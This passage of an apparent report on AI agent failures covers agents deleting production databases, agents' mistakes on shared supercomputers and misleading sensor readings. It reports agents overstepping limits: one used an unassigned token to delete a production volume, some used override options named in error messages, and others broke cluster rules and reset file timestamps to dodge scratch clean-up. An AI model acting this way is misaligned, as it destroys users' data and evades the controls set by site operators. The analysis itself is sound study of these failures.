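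Asking a person to approve the action may not solve the problem, because the person may share the assumption. Grigorev saw that the agent intended to run `terraform destroy` and let it continue, because its reasoning seemed logical and he believed they were still cleaning up duplicates. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform. They now produce a plan that lists the intended changes, and he reviews it and runs the commands himself. He is more likely to catch an error in a list than in a plausible argument, because a production database is hard to miss in a list of deletions.

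### The agent or the platform

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but calls Railway's failures arguably worse. A single request, authorised by a token created for managing domains, deleted a production volume without confirmation. On this view, mistakes are inevitable, and a platform should be built to limit the damage. Madden goes further and calls such losses "tool failures". He has an interest in saying this because he is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but the case of the Railway customer who made the same mistake supports his point.

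Railway accepts part of the criticism. Abdelwahab says the company already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments when he claims that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. A token restricted to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But none of the three token types Abdelwahab lists limits the holder to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Only a separate login system for outside apps offers finer permissions. Railway has since changed its API so that it, too, keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware describes the company's post as an apparent admission of some blame.

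Crane also wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. An ordinary confirmation would probably do little, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as it can send the original request. Madden notes that error messages in database tools often name the option that overrides the warning, and that agents then use it. Delaying permanent deletion works better here, because it protects the data even when neither the agent nor the user suspects a problem.

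The case against the agent is that permission to do something doesn't make it reasonable. The PocketOS agent met an obstacle while working on a task in staging. Instead of reporting the problem, it searched for a token that nobody had given it for this purpose and used it to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. If the agent had known that the volume held production data, it might have left the volume alone, but using the token would still have gone beyond its task, so the incident is a failure of judgement as well as a context failure.

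Users made wrong assumptions too. Crane stored the token because he believed it could only manage domains, and Grigorev believed his backups would survive if the database was deleted. Commenters on X said Crane was partly to blame because he had given an agent critical work. Grigorev calls the Terraform incident his own fault. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

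The loss at PocketOS required both the agent's mistake and the platform's design. The platform is the better place to start preventing another, because a single change to an API protects every customer from careless people as well as from agents. That wouldn't help in all four cases, since the files lost through the junctions were on the developer's own computer, with no hosting company to hold them for 48 hours. A copy elsewhere would have saved them, and Reddit users mostly blamed him for not keeping one. But he had told the agent to leave the live files alone, and it tried to, using a script that didn't recognise a junction.

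## Unstated rules and hardware differences on supercomputers

On a shared supercomputer, an agent's actions depend on many facts that are specific to the site and don't appear in the project's files. High-performance computing (HPC) means computing on large clusters of machines that many research groups share. Users connect to a login node, a shared machine for editing, compiling and preparing work. Calculations run on compute nodes, which users reach by submitting a job, a script with a request for processors, memory and time. A scheduler, such as the widely used Slurm, queues the job and assigns machines to it when they become free. Most sites group their machines into partitions, each with its own queue, limits and access rules.

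An agent on a login node therefore prepares work for a machine it hasn't seen, and may not find out for hours whether its assumptions were right.

### One job from login node to result

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to run a flood simulation, written in C, on 128 processor cores spread over four compute nodes. The program uses MPI, a library that links processes across machines so they can work on one problem. Every step in running it depends on a fact about the site.

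| Step | Fact it depends on | Likely result of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Load a compiler and libraries | Names and versions of the site's software modules | An error, or a version the project wasn't written for |
| Compile the program | Processor type of the compute nodes | A crash on the compute node |
| Link and launch it | The site's MPI library and the launcher that goes with it | 128 separate copies of the simulation |
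| Choose a partition | Its processors, accelerators and access rules | A rejection, or unsuitable hardware |
| Request time | The partition's time limit | A job that never starts |
| Request memory | Memory per node and the program's needs | A job that dies partway through |
| Charge the job | Credit left in the project's account | A blocked job, or wasted credit |
| Save the result | Storage quotas and deletion rules | Incomplete or missing output |

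Some of these mistakes produce no error message. In *Thinflow*, Schulze, Rasch and colleagues (2026) moved a set of benchmark programs between three partitions on two supercomputers. They found that the site's MPI installation determines whether `srun` or `mpirun` starts the processes as one linked job. With the wrong command, each of a flood simulation's 128 processes may run the entire simulation by itself. All of them finish normally, and they may all write to the same output file.

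The benchmark programs stayed the same on all three partitions, but each partition needed between 67 and 79 lines of its own settings. Login nodes also caused trouble because they can have a different number of cores from compute nodes, so a script that counts cores on a login node can request the wrong number. Some compute nodes have no network access, so the researchers had to install one program's packages from the login node in advance.

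Agents can lose track of how much project credit they have spent. In *VibeCodeHPC*, Hayashi, Morita and colleagues (2025) had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 speed up programs on a supercomputer at Nagoya University. The agents had a budget of at most 1,000 points and a script that calculated their spending from a log of each job's start and end times. When a single agent did all the work, it sometimes forgot that the script existed or left jobs out of the log, and the script then showed zero points spent.

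### A crash and a job that never starts

Suppose the agent makes two mistakes with the flood simulation. It compiles the program on the login node with the option `-march=native`, which tells the compiler to use every instruction that the current processor supports. The login node is newer than the compute nodes and supports AVX-512, a set of instructions for processing many numbers at once. A short test on the login node passes. The agent then requests 36 hours in a partition with a 24-hour limit.

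By default, Slurm accepts a job that exceeds the partition's time limit, returns a job number, and leaves the job pending, possibly forever. In the queue listing, the job has the same status as any job waiting its turn. Only the reason given next to it, `PartitionTimeLimit`, shows that something is wrong. An agent that looks only at the status could tell the researcher that the job is in the queue and wait for days. Administrators can make Slurm reject such jobs immediately by changing the `EnforcePartLimits` setting, so the result of the same mistake can differ between sites.

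Once the agent shortens its request to 24 hours, the job starts and then crashes with the message "Illegal instruction", because the compute nodes don't support AVX-512. The crash may happen immediately, or hours later when the program first reaches such an instruction. The message doesn't mention the login node, and the code has no bug for the agent to find. The agent should have compiled the program on a compute node or set the older processor as the target.

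The time limit kept the job from starting, so the processor problem couldn't show up as a crash. When wrong assumptions appear one at a time, each can mean another wait in the queue. If the agent has made three mistakes that show only when the job starts, and each attempt waits two hours, it loses six hours before it submits a job that works.

The agent could have looked up both facts in seconds. Slurm's `sinfo` command lists the time limit of each partition, and running `lscpu` on a compute node shows that node's processor. Other facts in the table are harder to get. Many sites delete old files from scratch storage, the fast disks meant for temporary data, but the rule may appear only on the site's web pages or in an email to users, in which case no command on the cluster would return it.

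### What Harvard's agents learned and forgot

People who use agents already account for much of the work on at least one large research cluster. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports on activity on a Harvard cluster with more than 1,740 compute nodes, where 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Users of agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor made up 19.5 percent of the observed users but accounted for 55.8 percent of job submissions, 29.1 percent of processor time and 42.7 percent of GPU time.

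The agents often seemed to test assumptions by submitting jobs. Of the agents' jobs, 32.7 percent finished within a minute and 10.3 percent ended in cancellation, compared with 9.3 percent and 2.3 percent of human jobs. Most cancellations led to a new submission. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn about a site, but it uses resources that everyone on the cluster shares. Agents sent the scheduler 3.18 queries for every job they submitted, while humans sent 1.87.

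Agents responded well to errors they could see. After a job ran out of memory, they evidently used the error message, repeating the same memory request only 3 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for humans. Some of the humans may have had good reason to repeat the request, such as having switched to a smaller input.

The agents seemed much worse at remembering a failure later. Of the agent users who had any failures, 57 percent had the same failure on at least two separate occasions. The median gap was 9.1 hours, and 46 percent of the repeats came on a different calendar day. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents learn within a session but not between sessions. This is expected, since the next session starts without the failure in its context.

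However, the 3 percent and the 57 percent measure different things. The first is a share of resubmissions, while the second is the share of users with at least one repeat, which rises with the number of failures. If agents repeated a mistake after 3 percent of failures, at random, a user whose agents had 28 failures would have a

1 − 0.97²⁸ ≈ 57 percent

chance of at least one repeat. This would be true even if the agents forgot nothing between sessions. The study gives no equivalent of the 57 percent for humans, so it doesn't show that agents repeat their failures more often than people do.

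It is also unclear how many of the repeats came from a new session. The median agent process had been running for 7.5 days, far longer than the typical gap between repeats. According to Zheng and colleagues, 95 percent of the repeats came from "a distinct process submission", but that may only mean that a different command submitted the job. Some repeats could have happened within one long session, after a summary of the session's history left out the first failure.

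Agents also cannot learn from other users' failures. More than 2.1 million jobs ran an application that other users also ran. If a library used by such an application works only when compiled against the site's own MPI, each user's agent has to discover this separately. A shared record of failures could prevent this repetition, although failure logs can contain passwords and unpublished research.

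### Who did what

Agents and people use the same accounts, so the Harvard researchers had to infer which took each action. They attributed a process on a login node to an agent if a known agent program had started it, directly or through other programs. They attributed it to a human if it came from an interactive terminal with no agent involved, and excluded everything else. If an agent wrote a job script and its user submitted it from another terminal, the submission would be counted as human. The monitor checked the list of running processes five times a second, so it missed some very short commands.

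Zheng and colleagues attribute the submissions behind the 55.8 percent figure sometimes to users who run agents and sometimes to the agents themselves. If the figure covers everything these users submitted, the agents' own share is smaller. They also point out that agent users and other users are different populations. People with a lot of jobs to run may be more likely to adopt an agent, so the agents may not be why these users submit so much.

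### Broken rules and unset variables

Agents at Harvard also broke the cluster's rules. They ran calculations directly on login nodes, put production work on partitions meant for tests, and used a folder held in memory as scratch storage. Zheng and colleagues see this as agents putting finishing their task above site policy. Ignorance explains some of these cases equally well, because an agent that computes on a login node may never have seen the rule against it. Zheng and colleagues also observed agents resetting the timestamps on large numbers of files to stop the cluster from clearing them out of scratch storage. Ignorance explains this poorly, because an agent would have reason to do it only if it or its user knew about the clean-up. Telling the agent about the rule again would probably not help.

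The most dangerous command in the study was `rm -rf $VAR/`, which deletes the folder whose name is stored in the variable `VAR`. If the variable is unset, the command becomes `rm -rf /`, which means "delete the entire file system". The variable was unset in 3.5 percent of uses. Zheng and colleagues don't report any losses from this. The standard Linux version of `rm` refuses to delete `/`, and ordinary users can't delete files that they don't have permission to change. But `rm` doesn't refuse the similar command `rm -rf $VAR/*`, which, with `VAR` unset, would delete every file the user is allowed to delete.

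Slurm sets the environment variable `SLURM_JOB_ID` inside a job but not on the login node, and a variable such as `SCRATCH` may exist at one site but not at another. A clean-up script that works on one system can therefore be dangerous on another. Writing `${VAR:?}` instead of `$VAR` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty, which protects against an agent wrongly assuming that the variable is set.

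### Why queue length misleads

An agent with access to several supercomputers also has to decide where to send each job. The number of jobs already waiting on each system can be a misleading guide. In *Diamond Agent*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitored four American supercomputers for 27 hours. DeltaAI had a median of 823 jobs waiting, but also a median of 35 free GPUs. One partition of another system, Anvil, had fewer jobs waiting but only one free GPU.

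A job can wait while GPUs are free because it needs more GPUs than are available, depends on another job that hasn't finished, or belongs to someone who has reached a limit on running jobs. The flood simulation with the 36-hour request would also count as waiting, although it would never start. These waiting jobs don't necessarily delay a small job, because schedulers can use short jobs to fill gaps that are too small for the jobs ahead of them.

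Xie and colleagues built Diamond Agent, a system that lets one agent use several supercomputers from outside. The user or the agent describes each job as a range, from the least it needs to run correctly to the most it could usefully use. Ordinary program code then rules out every partition that

- the user isn't authorised to use, or that the site has blocked
- has the wrong processor architecture, or accelerators of the wrong type or with too little memory
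- has too little capacity or too short a time limit
- can't run the job's container
- would take the user over a site limit or over the credit set aside for the job

For each remaining option, the program estimates the time to completion as

Ĉ = Ŵ + R̂ + Ê

where Ŵ is the wait in the queue, R̂ the running time, and Ê the time needed to set up the software if it isn't already there. It chooses the option with the lowest total. If two options tie, it prefers the one that uses the smaller share of the credit left at its site, then the one that wastes less specialised hardware, and then the user's preference. When the researchers requested at least 200 GB of memory per accelerator, which none of the systems had, the program rejected the request and gave a reason for each system. It should catch the 36-hour flood simulation in the same way, before the job ever reached a queue.

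To test how well each policy chose a system, the researchers ran 19 rounds in which they submitted identical jobs to all the suitable partitions within a few seconds of each other. They then compared the partition each policy would have chosen with the one where the job finished first.

| Policy | Median time to completion | Mean time to completion | Chose the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use Delta, one of the four systems | 227 s | 1,422 s | 0% |
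| Shortest queue | 322 s | 738 s | 47% |
| Diamond Agent | 196 s | 817 s | 47% |
| Fastest in hindsight | 194 s | 281 s | 100% |

Using current information was clearly better than always using the same system. The evidence that Diamond Agent was better than choosing the shortest queue is weaker. Its typical job finished sooner, but its mean time was worse because a few jobs that needed four GPUs waited much longer than it had estimated. With only 19 rounds, a few bad choices can strongly affect the mean. The jobs also did nothing except wait for three or five minutes, so the test measured queue delays, not how well each system suited a real program.

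The amount of hardware requested also matters. In another test, a model proposed a range of one to four GPUs for a machine learning job. Four GPUs ran the training 3.7 times as fast as one, so an agent that knew only the code would have requested all four. But the four-GPU job took an average of 345 seconds from submission to completion, compared with 58 seconds for one GPU and 55 for two, because it spent so long in the queue.

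Even when the model has all the facts, there is some reason to let program code handle the rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling*, Sharma and Kunkel (2025) asked 21 models to assign four tasks to three machines and stated every constraint in the prompt. Only about half of the models met all the constraints. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

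### Submitting jobs when the site is simple

Agents can submit jobs very reliably when the site works mostly as they expect. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) asked an agent 432 times to run LAMMPS, a program that simulates the movement of atoms. Some requests included the exact command, while others were deliberately vague, such as "run LAMMPS". The agent had tools to inspect the queue, submit jobs and read their logs, and it had to check the simulation's settings before submitting. It succeeded 423 times (97.9 percent).

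Sochat and Milroy give two incompatible accounts of the nine failures. In one, the agent caused only two of them (0.5 percent of the runs), by joining an option to a file name and writing `-in.reaxff.hns` instead of `-in in.reaxff.hns`. The other seven came from faults in the scheduler, Flux, or in the running job. In the other account, the agent caused all nine (2.1 percent), because it also put a stray "False" in one command and requested too few resources in the remaining six, which then timed out.

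Both figures are low, but the experiment removed most of the difficulties that arose in the flood simulation. The program was already built for the right processor, all five machines were identical, the researchers emptied the queue before each run, and no other users competed for the machines. The result shows that an agent can turn a request into a correct command when someone has already prepared the program and the machines.

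In a second experiment in the same paper, Sochat and Milroy set up six small cloud clusters, some with Arm processors and some with x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD. They submitted 11 programs ten times each under each of two conditions. In the first, the scheduler had no information about what each program needed and chose a cluster at random. Only 53 of the 110 jobs ran. Of the 57 failures, 43 happened because the program was built for the other type of processor. This mismatch is more extreme than the one that crashed the flood simulation, since Arm and x86 processors have entirely different instruction sets.

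In the second condition, an agent running Claude Opus 5 first inspected the files of each program and listed its requirements for processor, memory and network. With these lists, the scheduler never chose the wrong type of processor, and 96 of the 110 jobs (87 percent) ran. The 48 percent baseline came from random choice, not from another agent. The most important fact had been in the program files from the start, but the scheduler could not use it until the agent passed it on. The main benefit of the lists was to exclude clusters where a program could not run at all. They did not reliably make programs faster, since only five of the ten programs that the researchers could compare ran better with them, one by a factor of 3.3.

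Thirteen of the remaining 14 failures occurred when a program's communication library didn't find the network hardware it needed. A separate agent launched the programs and could change their settings, but Sochat and Milroy think it gave up too early. It had a command to run, but not the reasons for choosing that command or the number of attempts it was allowed.

### Code tuned for one machine

Agents that optimise a program often use features of the machine they are working on. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such code works on different hardware. Agents using three open-weight models sped up short pieces of code on an AMD MI300A, a chip that combines an x86 processor with a GPU. The researchers then ran the finished code on an NVIDIA GH200, which has an Arm processor and an NVIDIA GPU, but skipped any code that used features specific to the first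 machine. The last column of the table combines the other two columns, counting skipped code as a failure.

| Language | Skipped as specific to the first machine | Correct, of the rest | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (processor) | 29% | 99% | 70% |
| Fortran (processor) | 0% | 93% | 93% |
| HIP (GPU) | 25% | 95% | 71% |
| Triton (GPU) | 4% | 98% | 94% |

The choice of language made a large difference. C lets programmers use instructions that only x86 processors have, and HIP lets them use features that only AMD's GPUs have. The agents used these in at least a quarter of their C and HIP solutions. In Fortran and Triton, the compiler makes more of the hardware-specific choices and can change them for a new machine.

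The code that did transfer kept its advantage. Solutions that were among the fastest on the AMD chip were generally among the fastest on the NVIDIA one, with rank correlations of 0.84 or higher. The average speedup even grew by 9 to 61 percent, measured against a baseline compiled with Numba, a Python compiler, and timed on the same machine. Code from other sources has done much worse. Budanaz and colleagues cite an audit that reran the reference patches of two performance benchmarks. Only 39 of 102 patches in one benchmark and 11 of 140 in the other still produced a measurable improvement.

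The task was to make the code fast on the AMD chip, so using that chip's special features was reasonable. It becomes a context failure if the user plans to run the code elsewhere and the agent doesn't know. Code that uses instructions the new chip lacks will at least usually crash or fail to compile. The 1 to 7 percent of transferred solutions that were no longer correct are more worrying, since some may run and give a wrong answer. The test also covered only short pieces of code. A full application contains many such pieces, and one that depends on the old machine can stop the whole program from running on the new one.

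A program may run correctly on several GPU models but suit some better than others. Harvard's cluster has several generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and a newer model isn't always the better choice. Zheng and colleagues point out that the recent B300 is much faster at the low-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, but less attractive for simulations that need high precision. An agent can't make this choice if the cluster's description of a partition lists only "GPU".

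Tests on one machine can also miss errors that appear on another. Hayashi and colleagues found that GPU code their agents had written for a fluid simulation lacked a step that makes parallel threads wait for each other. The code had passed every correctness test, because the error appears only with certain thread timings. The agents had worked only on the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and the same code could give wrong results on a GPU with different timing.

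## Unreliable sensors and delayed readings in physical systems

An agent on a supercomputer can run `lscpu` and get a correct description of the processor. An agent that heats a greenhouse or moves a robot arm depends on sensors, which can be wrong without any sign of it in the tool result. Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse and has instructions to turn on the heating whenever the air is below 22 °C. It asks for the temperature and gets this made-up result:

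```
{"sensor": "T2", "temperature": 25}
```

The agent leaves the heating off. If the air is really at 21 °C, the plants get too cold, even though the harness passed on the whole result and the model read it correctly. The observation isn't stale in Liu's sense either, because a fresh reading from the same sensor would also return 25 °C.

Mistakes with physical equipment can also be harder to undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in different environments, notes that physical systems have no general equivalent of restoring a software snapshot. For example, no one can recover a frozen seedling the way Railway could recover the PocketOS database.

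### What a reading leaves out

To use the number 25 safely, an agent needs to know several things about the sensor that produced it. Engineers call such facts metadata.

| Missing fact | How the reading could mislead the agent |
|---|---|
| Unit | The same air is 25 in Celsius and 77 in Fahrenheit |
| Calibration | The sensor may have read too high since the day of its installation |
| Drift | The sensor was accurate at first, but its error has grown |
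| Noise | Repeated readings of the same air may vary by 0.1 °C or by 2 °C |
| Placement | The sensor may hang next to a heating pipe |
| Age | The tool may return the last stored value, from an hour ago |
| Condition | A broken sensor may keep repeating its last value |

Some of these problems show up in the readings. A reading of 77 in a greenhouse suggests Fahrenheit, and a reading of exactly 25.0 all night suggests a broken sensor. Slow drift is much harder to notice. If the error grows by a tenth of a degree each week, the readings look like those of a mild spring. The agent could detect the drift only by checking something other than the sensor's readings, such as a second thermometer or the date of the last calibration.

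Designers don't always tell the model how old or accurate its sensor readings are. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on agents that keep industrial processes running despite faults, describes an earlier system by Song and colleagues in which a language model controlled a building's heating and cooling. At each step, the prompt contained the goal, some examples of past situations and actions, and the current sensor readings. The paper's description doesn't mention the age or accuracy of those readings.

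*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025), a survey, classifies errors caused by a distorted camera lens or a drifting motion sensor as "perception hallucinations". The term is a little misleading for the greenhouse, since the model didn't make anything up. The agent's context was incomplete because it didn't include the fact that T2 had drifted, and a stronger model would do no better unless it had some reason to doubt the reading of 25.

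### Two thermometers that disagree

Suppose the greenhouse has a second thermometer, T1, which reads 21 °C. The classical way to combine two readings x₁ and x₂ is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ is a sensor's standard deviation, or how widely its readings scatter at a constant temperature, and σ² is the variance. If both sensors have a standard deviation of 0.5, each gets a weight of 4, and the estimate is (4 × 21 + 4 × 25) / 8 = 23 °C. If T2's standard deviation is really 2, its weight is only 0.25, and the estimate is (4 × 21 + 0.25 × 25) / 4.25, or about 21.2 °C. The agent should leave the heating off in the first case and turn it on in the second. The two readings are the same in both cases, so the agent can't use them to determine which estimate is right.

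The agent can still use the disagreement to check its assumptions about the sensors. If both standard deviations were 0.5, the difference between the readings would have a standard deviation of about 0.71. A gap of 4 degrees would then be more than five standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than one time in ten million. If T2's standard deviation is 2, a gap this large happens about one time in twenty. An agent that assumes 0.5 for both sensors should therefore not accept 23. Probably one of the figures is wrong, one sensor is biased, or the sensors are measuring different air, perhaps because one hangs in the sun. If one of the two sensors is right, the temperature is close to 21 or 25, not 23.

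Weighting readings by variance reduces the effect of random noise but doesn't remove bias. Suppose sensors T1 and T2 both have a scatter of 0.5 °C, but T2 has drifted and reads 4 °C too high. Averaging 100 independent readings from T2 reduces the scatter to 0.05 °C but leaves the 4 °C error. A program that estimated each sensor's reliability from its scatter would weight both equally, and its combined estimate would be 2 °C too high until someone repaired or recalibrated T2.

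Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe the same problem with predictions from language models. In one study of molecule design, every model tested underestimated the same quantity, so weighting some models more than others couldn't remove the error. They also warn about rare, very large errors. A Kalman filter, the standard program for combining measurements over time, assumes normally distributed errors, so it gives an occasional extreme reading the same weight as an ordinary one. Robust versions give such readings less weight.

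### Readings that arrive late

If a robot moves in a straight line at speed v, and its last position reading is τ seconds old, the reading is wrong by

d = v × τ

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s is 2 m from where a four-second-old reading placed it. An agent that knows the robot's speed and the age of the reading can correct for this, as long as the robot hasn't turned. To calculate the age, the agent needs to know when the measurement was taken. A timestamp added when the reading reaches the agent's computer doesn't account for any delay in getting there.

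Whether a delay causes a failure depends on how much error the task allows. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a block and puts it down elsewhere. The language model Llama 3 planned the movements in half of the runs, and a fixed script planned them in the other half. In one condition, the observation was half a second old and showed the block 2.5 cm too high, because the block had still been settling onto the table. Both planners succeeded in all 15 runs, since the gripper tolerated an error of about 3.5 cm.

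The experiment provides little evidence about moving objects or longer delays. Joy had planned delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator stored only half a second of history, so every run had the same delay. If the block had been on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm/s, a half-second delay would have put it 5 cm from its reported position, which is outside the gripper's tolerance.

The model's response time adds to the delay. In Joy's experiment, runs with the language model averaged 15.8 seconds, mostly because of the model, compared with 0.15 seconds for the script. But each run covered at most 5.25 seconds of simulated time, so the simulation must have paused while the model was planning. A real conveyor belt would have carried the block about a metre and a half in that time.

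### When the numbers barely affect the answer

Language models also mishandle readings that are correct and recent. *LOCA-bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent searches a factory's sensor records for values outside their normal range. In one run, the agent retrieved the correct data for machine M006 but copied wrong values into its own code. Its report then listed normal readings from M006 as out of range.

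Interpreting several readings together is harder. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) gave 12 models the readings of eight sensors on a simulated espresso machine and asked them to identify the fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 61.1 percent of its first guesses correct. The models had particular difficulty with scale in the water circuit, which they had to infer from a chain of effects. Scale raises the resistance, which slows the flow and leaves less coffee in the cup. All eight sensors worked, but on a real machine an agent would also have to consider whether a strange reading came from a broken sensor.

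*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tests how models respond when a sensor contradicts a person. In one example, a smartwatch's motion data shows that its owner is walking, while the owner says, "I'm sitting at my desk working." The researchers wrote 252 such conflicts and asked four open models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, to choose between four answers. One answer matched the sensor data, which was always right, and another matched the user's claim. The table shows the range across the four models. In the remaining cases, the model chose an answer that neither source supported.

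| Type of data | Example | Followed the sensor | Followed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | `tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801` | 0–1.6% | 90–100% |
| Smart home | `M015_Kitchen ON` | 8.3–37.5% | 62.5–91.7% |
| Health | `Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm` | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The activity-recognition tests used 144 of the conflicts. Across four models, that makes 576 cases, the number given in the paper's abstract. The paper's text gives the range of trust in the user as 88.8 to 100 percent, but the lowest value in its table is 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "authority inversion" because the models follow the source that should have had less authority.

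To explain it, they looked at the models' internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, just before each answer. Only a few directions in this space affect the choice between A, B, C and D. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the state changed when they added the sensor data to the question, and what part of the change lay along those directions. They call the ratio of the two lengths the context integration ratio:

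CIR = (length of the part that can affect the answer) / (length of the whole change)

A change in a random direction would score about 0.03 in a model whose state has 4,096 numbers. The motion data scored between 0.027 and 0.080, and the user's claim between 0.066 and 0.165. The motion data therefore changed the model's state, but mostly in ways that had no effect on its answer.

In a further test, the researchers pushed the internal state directly towards the correct answer. This corrected 80.2 percent of 802 wrong answers, while pushes of the same size in random directions corrected none. The result confirms that these directions control the answer, but it is weaker evidence about why the sensor data has so little effect. Pushing the internal state isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction.

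They also tried a correction that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It blends the model's internal state with the state it would have had if given only the question, which weakens the influence of the user's claim. In the two models they tested, accuracy on activity recognition rose from 0–1.6 percent to 21.9–27.5 percent, but random guessing among four answers would score 25 percent. The correction seems to have stopped the models from following the user's claim without getting them to use the sensor data.

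The models may have followed the user because they couldn't interpret the 14 motion measurements, rather than because they trusted the user more than the sensors. When the paper tested the same two models on sensor data alone, they answered only 28.6 and 40.5 percent of all the questions correctly. Training to please users doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, had no training to follow instructions or satisfy users but still followed the user in at least 90 percent of the activity conflicts.

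### Is it sensible to distrust a sensor?

Sensors do drift and break, so a model that believes the user over the sensor may sometimes be right. For example, the smartwatch's owner might be at a desk while someone else is wearing the watch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that the sensor data in their tests was always correct and unambiguous, so the tests measure whether a model can use good data at all. They add that a model with real doubts about sensors should doubt them whatever the data's format, but the preference for the user disappeared when the data consisted of labelled health measurements with a normal value for comparison.

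The second reply is good evidence that the models weren't weighing the reliability of the two sources. It is weaker evidence that the format alone was responsible, because the health questions differed from the activity questions in other ways. In three of the four models, the user's claims had a lower context integration ratio on the health questions, so those claims may have been less convincing. The models also didn't always use the health data well. Llama chose the sensor's answer in only 5 percent of the health conflicts, and an answer that neither source supported in 83 percent.

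Describing the same data in words is a fairer test of format. It raised Llama's accuracy across all the conflicts from 4.0 to 15.5 percent, but the smallest model's accuracy stayed at 15.1 percent.

The study's choice of models and questions also limits its findings. The largest model uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, and the researchers didn't test the large commercial models that many agents run on. The models had to answer with a single letter, whereas an agent could write out its reasoning, run a calculation or ask the user to check the watch. The researchers generated the sensor data from statistical descriptions and wrote the users' claims from templates. The sensors were correct by design, so the study didn't test how a model behaves when the user is right and the sensor is wrong. The correction requires access to the model's internals, nearly doubles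 the response time, and lowered accuracy to between 23 and 29 percent when there was no conflict.

Zhang and colleagues argue that when a sensor and a person disagree, designers should have decided explicitly which source has priority for that kind of question. They don't think the sensor should always have priority, because a person knows more about their own pain or tiredness than a heart-rate monitor does. They also argue that designers should avoid putting raw sensor numbers into prompts.

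One way to do this is to let ordinary program code interpret and combine the measurements and give the model only the result. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot search system, COCO-TAMP, that comes close to this. A language model suggests where people usually keep household objects, and a statistical program combines these suggestions with what the robot observes. In simulation, the system cut average planning and search time by 62.7 percent compared with a version without the model's knowledge. When the language model itself had to update the estimates of where things were, the robot failed in three of five trials.

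### How much a wrong reading matters

A wrong reading can lead to a wrong action without doing much damage. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) measured both wrong actions and the damage they did in a simulation of 20 building zones over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a simple rule, not a language model, increased the ventilation in any zone whose carbon dioxide sensor read at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm). Saad Saoud compared this controller with an ideal one that applied the same rule to the true level.

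The two controllers made different decisions 2.59 percent of the time with normal drift and 7.00 percent of the time with eight times as much. The air was hardly any worse even at the highest level of drift, where the time above 1,000 ppm differed by about 0.2 percentage points and a comfort score out of 100 fell by less than 0.1. When a fifth of the readings were missing, the controllers disagreed 3.89 percent of the time, again with almost no effect on the air.

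Saad Saoud suggests three reasons. Many of the wrong decisions happened when the true level was close to 1,000 ppm, where it makes little difference whether the ventilation increases. Unnecessary and missed increases were about equally common, so they partly cancelled out. Carbon dioxide levels also change slowly, so a single wrong decision has little effect.

Filtering the readings made the decisions worse. When the controller used the median of the last three readings, it disagreed with the ideal controller 6.31 percent of the time under normal drift, more than twice as often as the version without a filter. The filter reduced noise, but three readings cover about half an hour, so the controller reacted late.

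These reassuring results may not apply to other systems. The building is entirely synthetic, and on one measure a bad sensor could do little harm, because even the ideal controller left the air above 1,000 ppm for 41.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent when the ventilation never increased. The simulated drift also moved up and down at random. Saad Saoud did not test a constant bias, such as a sensor that always reads 200 ppm too low, and expects that it could be more damaging because its errors don't cancel out. In some systems, a single error also can't be undone. If a freezer of medical samples warms up once because of a wrong reading, later correct decisions won't save the samples.

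### Evidence from real equipment

There is little evidence on how language-model agents cope with faulty sensors in working robots, laboratories, factories or buildings. The closest case is an experiment described in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Researchers biased a sensor on a real laboratory system and gave an agent running GPT-4o a set of ready-made tools and a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real system. After the agent calibrated the sensor, the digital twin's typical error fell from 1.04 to 0.30 °C. This shows that an agent can correct a biased sensor when it has an independent model to compare it with, but not how often an agent would notice a fault that nobody had planted. The review also warns that chains of tool calls add delay and give errors more places to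 spread, and that researchers rarely measure these effects.

Agents have also adjusted real machinery whose sensors worked. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents tuned the controller of a laboratory machine that moves a thin sheet of material from one roll to another. The controller regulates the sheet's tension and speed, and the agents reduced the tension error by 55.7 percent and the speed error by 82.4 percent. The main difficulty was that the simulation used to design the controller didn't match the machine.

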